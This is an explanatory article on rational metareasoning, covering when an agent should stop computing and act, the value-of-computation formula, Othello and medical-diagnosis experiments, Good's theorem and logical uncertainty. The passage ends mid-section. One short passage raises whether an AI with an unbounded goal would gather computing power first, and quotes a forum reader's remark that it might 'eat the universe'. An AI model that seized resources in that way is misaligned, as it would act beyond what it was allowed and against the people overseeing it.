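# When to stop computing and act: rational metareasoning for agents whose goals need unbounded thought

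## The question of when to stop thinking, and the ideas it rests on

Rational metareasoning is the branch of decision theory and artificial intelligence that deals with how long an agent should think before it acts. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. More thought can lead to a better choice, but it uses up time and computing power, and the chance to act may pass in the meantime. The central idea is to treat each further piece of thinking as an action, worth taking only if its expected benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

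A small bet illustrates the problem. Let S be a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The agent can take action A, which pays 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false, or action B, which pays 0.6 for certain. If it never acts, it gets 0. The agent thinks S is as likely to be true as false, so it expects 0.5 from A and should take B if it must act now.

Now suppose the agent could learn the truth about S before choosing. Half the time it would learn that S is true, take A and collect 1. The other half it would learn that S is false, take B and collect 0.6. On average it would get

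0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

which is 0.2 more than it gets by acting now. That 0.2 is the value of perfect information, and no amount of thinking about S can be worth more to this agent. All of it comes from the case where S is true, since on hearing that S is false the agent would just take B, as it was going to do anyway. So a search for a proof that costs 0.3 is a bad deal even if it is certain to succeed, and one that costs 0.05 and is certain to succeed is a good deal. Real searches rarely come with that certainty. The agent usually has to pay for each step without knowing how many more steps it needs, and if it keeps searching forever it loses even the 0.6.

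The agent therefore faces two decisions. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) calls the choice of a real-world action the object-level decision, and the choice of which computations to do before acting the metalevel decision. A chess program's object-level decision is which move to play, and its metalevel decision is which lines of play to examine and when to stop. In the bet on S, the object-level decision is between A and B, and the metalevel decision is whether to spend another step on S.

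### Free and complete thinking

The calculation above used the standard theory of rational choice. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it, and the agent has a credence in each outcome, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

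The rule is to take the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for it in the 1940s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* explains, anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising a sum of this form. One of these conditions is that someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.

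The formula doesn't account for the work of evaluating it. The theory assumes that thinking takes no time or effort, and that the agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Chess shows how strong these assumptions are. The rules determine the outcome of perfect play, so ideal agents would already know it. Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that two such agents who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, observed that working out the outcome by the textbook method would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

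Russell and Subramanian conclude in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They also see little value in the fallback of building a program that eventually returns the right answer to the question it started with. A chess program of this kind will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

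When delay makes an answer less valuable, an agent should usually stop thinking before it finds its best answer. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this in its section on computational limits with an "anytime" algorithm, which has an answer ready at every moment and tends to find better ones as it runs. The textbook subtracts a penalty proportional to the delay from the value of the answer. In its example, the result peaks at about 2.5 units of time, so the agent should act then. If it continues past 4.3 units, it ends up worse off than if it had acted on its first guess. But the agent can't see this curve while it is thinking. It has to guess how much a little more thought would help, and making that guess also takes time.

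### Logical uncertainty

Philosophers call the assumption that thinking is complete "logical omniscience", and it causes trouble even where computation takes little effort. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so a person who followed the theory exactly would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to account for the resources that thinking uses. He suspected, but could not show, that any such attempt would lead to paradox.

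The person in Savage's example is logically uncertain, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as being uncertain about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain tomorrow lacks a fact about the world and can learn it by observation, whereas someone who doesn't know the digit of π already has everything needed to work it out. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) makes the same point about probabilities, which in this setting describe doubt about sentences whose truth nobody has calculated yet and don't come from a random process.

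Mathematicians often have this kind of doubt. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had plenty of evidence but no proof. A proof of such a conjecture shows that it followed from the axioms all along. A mathematician who gave the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0.95 in 2016 was being sensible, but ordinary probability theory does not allow that credence.

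Probabilities that obey all the laws of logic are called coherent. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to everything provable in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any program that eventually halts, so a coherent agent must be certain of all these outputs, even when a program needs too much computation for anyone to run. If S has a proof from those axioms, the coherent credence in S is 1, and if S has a refutation, it is 0. The agent in the bet has a credence of 0.5 because it has found neither, and that credence is incoherent if a proof or refutation exists. A coherent agent would never need to think about S, so the question of when to stop would not come up.

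One can try to keep the rules by moving the uncertainty from S to what someone else knows about it. In 1983, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the truth about S and hasn't passed it on. The agent can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This keeps the probabilities consistent, but the agent is now unsure about a person instead of a theorem, and it still needs a reason to pick 0.5 over any other number.

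### Goals that need unbounded thought

In most examples from decision theory, the agent can tell whether it got what it wanted. Winning at chess is hard, but anyone who knows the rules can tell from the final position who won. Other goals are hard to evaluate even when the agent can see the whole outcome. A goal needs unbounded thought if no amount of computation fixed in advance is sure to be enough to determine how well an outcome satisfies it.

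The simplest case is a goal that depends on an unproved mathematical statement S. Suppose an agent wants a switch to be up if S is true and down if S is false. Moving the switch takes a second, but checking that it is in the right position requires proving or disproving S. The agent cannot know beforehand whether the shortest proof has ten lines or ten trillion, or whether its axioms allow a proof either way. The bet on S has the same structure, since the value of A depends on S.

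The second example comes from work on how to give an AI system a goal that its designers can't write down directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed defining the goal by describing a process that would work it out, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity". The process starts from a mathematical description of a particular human brain, placed in a hypothetical environment with access to an unlimited computer. The simulated person can build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, run simulations of whole worlds and think for as long as it takes. At the end the process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

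Nobody could run such a simulation, but the AI only has to reason about what the output would probably be, much as people predict what a friend would decide without simulating the friend's brain. This goal needs unbounded thought because it has no time limit. In the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the idea on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what happens if the simulated person accidentally starts an infinite loop. The reply was that a safety net could cut off any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, but that the person should ultimately be able to run computations of any length, which rules out every rule of the form "stop after N steps". Christiano didn't recommend giving these values to an actual AI. The goal was attractive because it was precise enough for people to find specific faults in it.

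A goal can also concern everything a program will ever do. Suppose an agent wants a certain program to run forever without printing an error message. Anyone watching will see an error if one occurs, but a program that has run cleanly for a billion steps may still fail at the next one. De Blanc notes in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) that a computation that finishes can look at only finitely many terms of an infinite sequence, so watching will never confirm success. The agent might find a proof that covers all the steps at once, but then it is again searching for proofs of unknown length.

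Goals about infinite histories can also leave an agent with no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which an agent should take a particular action at some point, but always does better by taking it one step later. If the agent waits whenever waiting looks better, it never takes the action. An agent that always sees some value in one more computation could get stuck in much the same way, although the delay in the paper's example has nothing to do with thinking.

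### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

The idea that a theory of rational choice should count the time and effort of choosing is about as old as modern decision theory. Good remarked in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, so real agents have reason to economise on them. In 1955 Simon called for replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with an account of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means setting a level that counts as good enough and taking the first option found that reaches it. In the bet on S, an agent content with 0.6 would take B at once, and an agent that held out for 0.9 would keep working on S. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the level chosen. According to Russell and Subramanian, researchers calculated the best level for certain problems,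 but satisficing never grew into a general theory of how a limited agent ought to decide.

A more quantitative approach came out of decision analysis, which applies expected utility to practical problems in business and engineering. In 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information, which measures a piece of information by how much it improves the decision that follows. The 0.2 in the bet on S is a value of this kind. Two years later Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, applied the same reasoning to calculation. Matheson compared several ways of analysing a bidding problem before placing the bid, including a full analysis, a numerical approximation and a Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Each had a cost and an expected improvement in the bid, and the analyst should pick the one whose improvement most exceeded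 its cost. Matheson also included "clairvoyance", or being told the answer, which shows how much there is to gain. The step from Howard to Matheson is short but important, because it treats a calculation like a market survey, as something one can buy before deciding and that may cost more than it is worth.

Good arrived at the same idea independently in 1968, while thinking about how a chess program should direct its search. In 1971 he named the standard "Type II rationality" and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I is the ordinary kind, which ignores those costs.

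For the next fifteen years or so, most AI researchers concluded from Simon's work that decision theory required too much computation for real machines, and built systems on rules of thumb instead. Eric Horvitz, a student of Howard's at Stanford, thought they had given up too early. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987, posted online in 2013), he argued that when a complete analysis is out of reach, a system should weigh the benefit of computing further against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result.

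Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, turned this into a working program called Protos, which tracked the progress of its own calculations and chose when to stop and recommend a treatment. In one test case, the patient's symptoms could come from a failing left ventricle or from too little fluid in the circulation. Delay reduced the value of treatment for both conditions, but in the model this value fell ten times as fast for heart failure. As Protos continued refining its probabilities, its diagnosis improved but the right treatment lost value. Horvitz found that it could be worthwhile to use some of the limited computing time to decide how to use the rest.

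Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published work that gave the problem a more general form. Hay and colleagues credit them with treating the metalevel as a sequence of decisions and explicitly modeling what each computation might reveal. Russell and Wefald used the method to control search in a program that played the board game Othello, with encouraging results. They also gave an early definition of bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine could run in its environment.

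Othello, chess and medical diagnosis are easier to handle than the goals described above because enough computation would solve them. An agent that cares about S, about the output of Christiano's simulation, or about everything a program will ever do has no guarantee that any amount of computation will be enough. It could think for a year and still not know whether another year would help. The first question is therefore when, if ever, such an agent would stop and act.

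The second question is whether an agent would put off its real goal to get more compute first. An agent that can't do enough thinking with the compute it has might well look for ways to do more. The question came up in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, when someone pointed out that the AI needn't run the simulation, only reason about it. Another reader replied that this might be true in principle but false in practice, and that an AI that really needed the answer might "eat the universe" for the computing power to get it.

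## Calculating what a further computation is worth

If the agent in the bet on S could learn whether S is true without any calculation, it would gain 0.2 on average. Usually the agent can only calculate one more step, which will probably leave S unsettled. Suppose that each step reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001 and has a 1 in 100 chance of settling S, with a proof and a refutation equally likely. The agent has to decide whether to take the first step before it knows the result.

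In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald give a general method for deciding when to stop computing and act. They measure the value of a search step in the same units as the value of an action in the world, so the agent can directly compare what it would gain and lose by thinking further.

### The value of computation

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the derivation, which begins with the agent's current best action, the one it would take if it had to stop thinking now. In the bet, this is B, worth 0.6.

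The agent next lists the possible results of the computation and their probabilities. One step of work on S can produce a proof (probability 0.005), a refutation (0.005) or no answer (0.99). For each result, the agent determines which action it would then take. It would switch to A after a proof and stay with B otherwise. The gain from a result is the value of the action the agent would then take minus the value of the action it had already planned to take. The gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for a proof and zero for the other results.

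The value of computation, or VOC, is the average of these gains minus the price of the step:

VOC = p₁[U₁(α₁) − U₁(α)] + p₂[U₂(α₂) − U₂(α)] + … − c.

Here α is the current best action, p₁ is the probability of the first result, α₁ is the best action after that result, U₁ is the agent's estimate of an action's value once it has seen that result, and c is the price. For the first step on S this gives

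VOC = 0.005 × 0.4 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.001 = 0.001.

The calculation is shorter in this case because the step has a 0.01 chance of delivering the whole value of perfect information, so its net value is 0.01 × 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.001. The agent should take the step, even though it will still choose B 199 times out of 200. If the deduction for computing rose above 0.002, the agent should choose B immediately. The 0.01 probability is assumed for this example, and finding such a number for a real calculation is a separate problem.

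Both actions inside each bracket of the formula have to be valued using what the agent knows after the computation. Suppose a chess program rates its first-choice move at 0.7 and its second choice at 0.5. It searches further, finds a trap that lowers the first move's rating to 0.1, and switches to the second. The search gained 0.4, because without it the program would have played the move worth 0.1 instead of the one worth 0.5. Comparing the second move's 0.5 with the old, mistaken estimate of 0.7 would wrongly show a loss of 0.2.

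An ideal agent would use the formula to find the computation with the highest value, do it, and repeat until no computation had a positive value. It would then take its current best action.

### Computations that cannot change the decision

Every gain in the formula comes from a change of action. If no possible result of a computation would change what the agent does, every bracket is zero and the computation is worth −c, so the agent should skip it.

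Suppose the prize for A in the bet is cut from 1 to 0.5. Even a proof of S would then leave B ahead by 0.6 to 0.5, so the agent has no reason to compute anything about S, although a proof would remove as much uncertainty as before. Many search methods choose the computation they expect to be most informative, so they can choose one that cannot improve the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) compares the expected gain in information with the expected improvement in the decision and finds that they agree under logarithmic loss, a way of scoring reported probabilities in which any gain in accuracy counts. Learning more about S would therefore always help an agent whose task was to report its credence in S. For other decisions, the two measures can differ. With the original prize of 1, for example, an agent choosing between A and B benefits only from results that move its credence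 across 0.6.

In a game, this principle lets a program ignore large parts of the search. A game-playing program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, in which each position is a node, and scores the positions at the far end. Suppose the best move it has found so far is worth 10 points, and it is considering whether to examine a position deep in the tree below another move. If the opponent has a different reply to that other move which holds the program to 7 points, the opponent will choose that reply whenever the deep position would give the program more. The other move can therefore never be worth more than 7, whatever the program finds in the deep position. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990, posted online in 2013) turns this reasoning into tests. For each position, the program calculates how good the position would have to be to affect the move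 above it, and how far even an unlimited improvement could raise that move. If the position fails either test, the program drops it along with everything below it.

### Russell and Wefald's simplifying assumptions

The formula is hard to apply exactly because the value of an unfinished computation depends on what the agent would do next, which might be more computation, whose value again depends on what follows. Liu's summary gives Russell and Wefald's general expression for this value, a probability-weighted average over all the ways the agent might continue. To use it, the agent would need to predict its own future thinking. Russell and Wefald made the problem manageable with a few assumptions.

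They had the agent compare single steps of computation, not long plans. They also had it value each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards, which is the single-step assumption. A rule that decides this way is myopic. The calculation for the bet was myopic because it included no value for anything the agent might do after the first step.

They also assumed that each computation changes the estimated value of only one action. The formula then becomes simpler. Let α now stand for the value of the current best action, and suppose the computation concerns some other action. If p(x) is the probability density for that action's new estimate x, the expected benefit before costs is

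∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

Estimates below α add nothing because the agent would ignore them. Those above α count in proportion to how far they exceed it. If the computation concerns the current best action, the benefit depends on how likely that action's estimate is to fall below the runner-up's, and by how much.

The bet on S meets this condition, because thinking about S changes the estimate for A and leaves B at 0.6. But suppose B paid 1 if S were false and 0 if it were true. Each action would then be worth 0.5, and learning the truth would guarantee a payoff of 1, for a gain of 0.5. An agent that considered A's value changing to 1 or 0 but kept B's at 0.5 would calculate a gain of only 0.25, because it would overlook that B is worth 1 when A is worth 0.

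The single-step assumption can cause worse mistakes. Suppose that each step gives a little evidence about S and moves the agent's credence up or down by 0.08, with equal probability. After one step the credence is 0.58 or 0.42. Neither reaches 0.6, so the agent would still choose B, and a myopic agent concludes that the step is worthless and stops. But if the first step raises the credence to 0.58, a second may raise it to 0.66, and then A is the better choice by 0.06. The chance of two upward moves is one in four, so the two steps have an expected benefit of 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015. Each step reduces the agent's expected utility by 0.001, so two reduce it by at most 0.002, and the myopic agent is wrong to stop.

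Russell and Wefald themselves showed in the 1989 paper that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Later work usually defines the value of computation without that assumption. *Learning to select computations* (2017), for example, defines it as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the utility lost by running the whole sequence of computations. That definition is correct, but using it requires solving the full sequential problem that Hay and colleagues formulated.

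### The Othello experiments

Russell and Wefald tested their simplified method on Othello, where their program, MGSS*, played against a standard alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta looks a fixed number of moves ahead along every line of play, except those it can show won't affect the result. MGSS* had no fixed depth. It repeatedly estimated which position was most worth examining next, and stopped when none was worth the time.

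MGSS* and alpha-beta used the same function to score positions, so MGSS* had no advantage in built-in knowledge of Othello. According to Russell and Wefald, it soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions.

Russell's later paper gives figures for an improved version, MGSS2. The original program had to generate every possible reply to a position at once, which is wasteful when a few are enough to show roughly what the position is worth. MGSS2 could generate replies one at a time and decide after each whether to look at another. It used statistics from earlier Othello positions to estimate what the unseen replies might be worth.

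| Opponent | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves deep | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves deep | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against alpha-beta at depth 2, MGSS2 matched its opponent's results while examining about a fifth as many positions. At depth 6, it won more games than alpha-beta and examined about a sixtieth as many positions. The number of games was small, and Russell described the results as preliminary. Because he had also adjusted the program's cost of time for each opponent so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta, the wins are weaker evidence than the reduction in search.

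Frank (1994), in the MIT master's thesis *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled criterion for when a game program should stop searching. But Frank also points out that although MGSS* did better for a given number of positions, nobody had shown that it did better for a given amount of computing time. Choosing each position took time, and the program's running time grew faster than the size of its search tree, so in practice it could not compete with alpha-beta on speed.

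Frank also noticed that the single-step assumption made MGSS* stop as soon as no single position could change its choice of move, even if two positions together could have changed it. This is the same failure as in the example with steps of 0.08.

### Horvitz's expected value of computation

Horvitz's medical program Protos rests on a similar calculation. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation, or EVC, as the expected net change in the agent's situation if it spends some amount of resources on further computation. When the benefits and costs simply add up, this comes to

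EVC = expected improvement in the decision − additional cost of computing.

Apart from the notation, this is Russell and Wefald's quantity, but Horvitz and colleagues usefully calculate it for any length of time t. Their rule is to stop when the cost exceeds the benefit for every t, not just for the shortest step. In the example with steps of 0.08, an agent following this rule would see that one step is worthless but two are worth taking.

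Their main example concerns a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the system has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure carries a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she goes on the ventilator needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, and a long hospital stay exposes her to pneumonia. Treatment is the better choice above some probability of respiratory failure, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.6 in the bet on S.

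Protos works out the probability of failure from a network of medical facts and the connections between them. A complete calculation may take too long, so the system keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability and gradually tightens them. In tests on an intensive-care network with 37 nodes, one way of dividing up the calculation produced 144 smaller problems. Each took about 12 seconds on the test computer, so all 144 would have taken almost half an hour. But the system tackled the most important problems first, and in a typical case the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, shrinking from 1 to about 0.25 after 72 seconds.

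This regular pattern lets the system estimate roughly how much another minute of computation would narrow the bounds, though not where the final probability will fall. Horvitz and colleagues assume that every value between the current bounds is equally likely, and average over the places where the narrower bounds could end up. If the threshold for treatment is 0.3 and the bounds are already 0.4 and 0.65, the recommendation can't change, so further precision is worth nothing. In their preliminary tests, the system could get much of the benefit of a complete calculation long before it finished one.

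They also define the expected value of perfect computation, which is what the agent would gain if it could finish the whole calculation instantly. For the bet on S, this equals the value of perfect information, 0.2, if the full calculation settles S.

### What a step of thought costs

So far, each step has carried a fixed charge of 0.001, like a fee for computer time. A fixed charge is easy to work with, and it makes thinking more worthwhile when more is at stake. If both prizes in the bet were ten times as large, the first step would have an expected benefit of 0.02, while the charge would still be 0.001.

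Discounting works differently. An agent discounts if it values a payoff less the later it arrives. Suppose that each step of thought reduces the value of every later payoff by a fraction d, and that there is no other charge. Acting now is worth 0.6. Taking one step and then acting is worth

(1 − d) × 0.602,

because the step raises the expected payoff by 0.002. The step is worth taking only if d is below 0.002/0.602, or about one third of one per cent. Multiplying the prizes by ten makes no difference here, because the loss from delay grows along with them. A rich prize justifies no more thought than a small one with the same proportions.

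The same calculation applies to a risk of missing the deadline. If each step carries a chance d that the offer disappears and leaves the agent with nothing, the expected value of one more step is again (1 − d) × 0.602, so the agent should keep thinking only if d is below 1 in 301. If the agent instead knows that the offer closes after exactly 50 steps, and the steps have no other penalty, it can take all 50 without loss but would lose the entire 0.6 by taking a 51st.

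In all of these cases the cost depends only on how long the agent thinks. Russell and Wefald also assumed this, which let them subtract a single cost of time from the benefit of a computation. The assumption fails for the patient with breathing trouble. Delay harms her if she is in respiratory failure, but in Horvitz and colleagues' model it does no harm if she isn't. Delay also makes treatment less effective, so the system needs to be more confident that she is in failure before the ventilator is worth its risks.

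In the bet, it matters a great deal which option loses value. Suppose the prize for A falls by 0.01 with each step while B stays at 0.6. The agent gives up nothing by thinking for one more step, since B will still be there, and its expected benefit is 0.005 × (0.99 − 0.6), or just under 0.002. Now suppose that B falls by 0.01 and A stays the same. After one step the agent expects

0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.59 = 0.592,

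which is less than the 0.6 it could have had, so it should act immediately. The agent was almost certainly going to take B, so a delay that erodes B costs it far more than the same delay to A. In general, thinking is expensive when it wears away the action the agent would otherwise take.

### When thinking is free

Now suppose the agent loses nothing by computing further. In 1967, Good proved that an agent which maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by getting free information before it chooses (Good's theorem), because it can always ignore the information. In the bet, the agent can still take B and get 0.6 after any result, and it can do better after a proof.

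Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* presents the proof as a comparison of two quantities. An agent that chooses now picks the action with the highest average value over all the possible results, and gets that average. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each result, and gets the average of those best values. The first quantity, a maximum of averages, is never greater than the second, an average of maxima. For one free step on S, acting now gives 0.6, the larger of 0.5 and 0.6, and taking the step first gives 0.602.

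The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea before Good, in an unpublished note from the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

Good's proof dealt with an experiment, which gives the agent a new fact. Thinking about S gives it no such fact and can only change its credence. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem still holds if the agent trusts its thinking. For example, if it supposes that it will end up with a credence of 0.9 in S, its present credence on that supposition must also be 0.9. Its credence now therefore equals the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by their probabilities. The bet passes this test, since 0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.5.

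An agent fails this condition if it expects the process to mislead it. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who believes the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks are safe, and so has good reason not to listen. A mathematician who tends to find false proofs late at night is in a similar position, and may do better to go to bed than to think about S, even if thinking used no resources.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent should take every free step, even if each one is worth taking. It compares acting now with acting after one more piece of information, and doesn't cover a plan that may never reach an action. Skyrms points out that if free information never runs out and the agent can always postpone its choice, an agent that takes every free step never acts. In the bet, it would end up with 0. Even when every step is free, the agent has to count the chance of never deciding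 as a drawback of the whole plan.

Other exceptions arise because learning something can change more than the agent's beliefs. In one of Schwarz's examples, a reader who wants to enjoy the suspense of a crime novel should turn down a free plot summary. Skyrms borrows another from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. One could say that the information in these cases isn't really free, and that the theorem covers only information that is.

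That answer doesn't help with agents that have imprecise beliefs, meaning a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.8 for S, instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide. This limits the theory of thinking about mathematics, where a single exact credence is often hard to justify.

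### When other agents respond to the thinking

The exceptions that matter most for the value of computation involve someone else who can predict or react to what the agent learns. For example, suppose the person offering the bet on S notices that the agent has started working on S to become better informed, and responds by lowering B from 0.6 to 0.59. One step of thought then leaves the agent with an expected 0.592, even if the computing time is free.

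The loss can occur without any visible sign of thinking if the other party is good at prediction. In another of Schwarz's examples, there are two boxes, and a psychologist has put $1 in whichever one she expects the chooser to take without further evidence. The chooser can therefore count on getting the dollar. Somebody who saw her do it then offers, in good faith and for free, a note saying which box holds the dollar. The note has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Anyone who reads it will follow it and expect only 90 cents, because the psychologist predicted what the chooser would do without the note.

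Philosophers disagree about how far such cases count against Good's theorem. Skyrms argued that it fails for evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that the agent had taken it, but holds for causal decision theory, which counts only what the action brings about. Schwarz thinks that the boxes refute the causal version too. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, replace the theorem with the principle that the value lies in making one's action depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing this. For a solitary agent working on S, this principle leads to the same advice as before.

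In bargaining, an agent might be better off thinking less. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units of money. Each writes down a demand, and if the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing. One agent has enough computing power to simulate the other and learn its demand before writing its own. If the weaker agent knows this, it can demand 9. The stronger agent will work that out and ask for 1, because 1 is better than nothing. If the stronger agent couldn't run the simulation and was known to insist on an even split, it would get 5, so its extra thinking costs it 4 units even though the computation itself is free.

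The same difficulty comes up in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. In a version called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out exactly what the predictor will conclude. The contents of the opaque box then look settled, and taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way. But the predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

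An agent that has thought less can still avoid this problem by adopting a policy before it works out the prediction. Under this policy, if it finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it will take only the opaque one and make the prediction false. A predictor that can reason about this policy is less likely to arrive at such a proof. The agent therefore has some influence over the prediction until it knows what the prediction is. This solution is only a sketch, and it works only if the predictor can recognise the policy.

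The idea comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for responding to everything it might learn and judges that policy as if it had not yet learned any of it. The approach also works in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent can adopt the policy of thinking until it can predict the other player's choice and then making the same choice. If the other player knows this, its best choice is to cooperate, because it can expect the agent to match whatever it does. The agent has to think long enough to discover this policy, but once it has worked out what the other player will do, it can no longer influence that choice.

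Such an agent still does best to choose its policy early and then keep thinking for as long as its resources allow, because the policy determines how it will use whatever it finds. In the bargaining example, the stronger agent could commit to demanding 5 before it runs the simulation. The weaker agent's best reply is then also 5, and the simulation can do no harm.

How early the agent should commit is much less clear. The formula for the value of computation needs an extra term for how other agents would respond to the computation, and estimating that term takes thought, which those agents may also predict. Finding the best policy from the updateless standpoint would take infinite computing power, so a real agent has to commit to something before it has worked out the best commitment.

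## Putting probabilities on calculations not yet done

The first step on S was worth 0.001 because the example gave it a 1 in 100 chance of settling the question. Past results can justify a number like that for a die or a market survey, but a proof search involves no luck. Suppose the agent's search program goes through all proofs in a fixed order. Either it settles S at some particular step, say the 312th, or it never does, and its instructions already determine which. If the answer comes at step 312, the first 311 steps are certain to fail. The agent needs a probability for each step because it hasn't worked this out, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it one.

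### Savage's digit of π

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π shows the problem with assuming that an agent is coherent. Suppose naming the digit correctly wins 1. Someone with no idea of the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1 and expect to win 0.1 by guessing. Knowing the digit would raise that to 1, so they should pay up to 0.9 for the calculation. A coherent agent already has a credence of 1 in the correct digit, so it should pay nothing for the calculation, which can't improve its bet.

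In the bet on S, a coherent agent likewise knows the result of every step in advance. Each step is then worth −0.001, so an agent that follows the formula for the value of computation never computes.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two separate problems in Savage's *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967): how to describe the beliefs of a person who knows the definition of π but not the digit, and how such a person should choose between ways of thinking when thinking uses up resources. Icard regards the second problem as more pressing and argues that one can solve it without settling the first. That is true of the general method, since the formula works with any probabilities the agent supplies, but an agent applying it to S still has to supply some.

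### Hacking's weaker demand

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same issue of the journal. Icard notes that this reply is often cited as the first suggestion that a theory of belief should include impossible worlds. The standard theory represents uncertainty as a list of ways the world might be, with a probability for each. A mathematical truth holds in every world on the list, so it gets probability 1. If the list also includes worlds where mathematical truths fail, an agent that doesn't yet know whether a mathematical claim S is true can give half its probability to worlds where S is true and half to worlds where it is false. Working on S then resembles an experiment, because a proof of S eliminates every world where S is false.

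Hacking also questioned the best-known argument for coherence, the Dutch book argument, according to which someone with incoherent credences will accept bets that are certain to lose money. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in S would pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if S is true. If S has a refutation, the agent is logically certain to lose its money. But a bookmaker who wants to exploit this has to know that S is false, and so has to do the calculation that the agent hasn't done. The threat of a sure loss is therefore much weaker when neither the agent nor the bookmaker knows the answer.

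Weakening coherence in this way permits a credence of 0.5 in S and a chance of 0.01 for the next step, but it also permits almost any other numbers. The agent's credences in S and in its negation should still add up to 1, and it should still respect the consequences it has actually drawn. Haim Gaifman, another philosopher who took up Hacking's idea, worked out how to apply these constraints to reasoning that mixes proof with probability. If a randomised test makes it 99.9 per cent likely that a number is prime, anything the agent deduces from the number's being prime must be at least that likely. The agent can use such rules to derive limits on one credence from another, but it still needs a credence to start with.

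### Credences that change with thought alone

This approach requires what Good called dynamic probabilities, which are degrees of belief that can change through thinking, without new evidence from outside. A chess player's estimate of the chance of winning changes during a long analysis, although the pieces haven't moved. In the bet on S, an agent might start with a credence of 0.5, find that a promising attempt to prove S fails, and lower its credence to 0.45.

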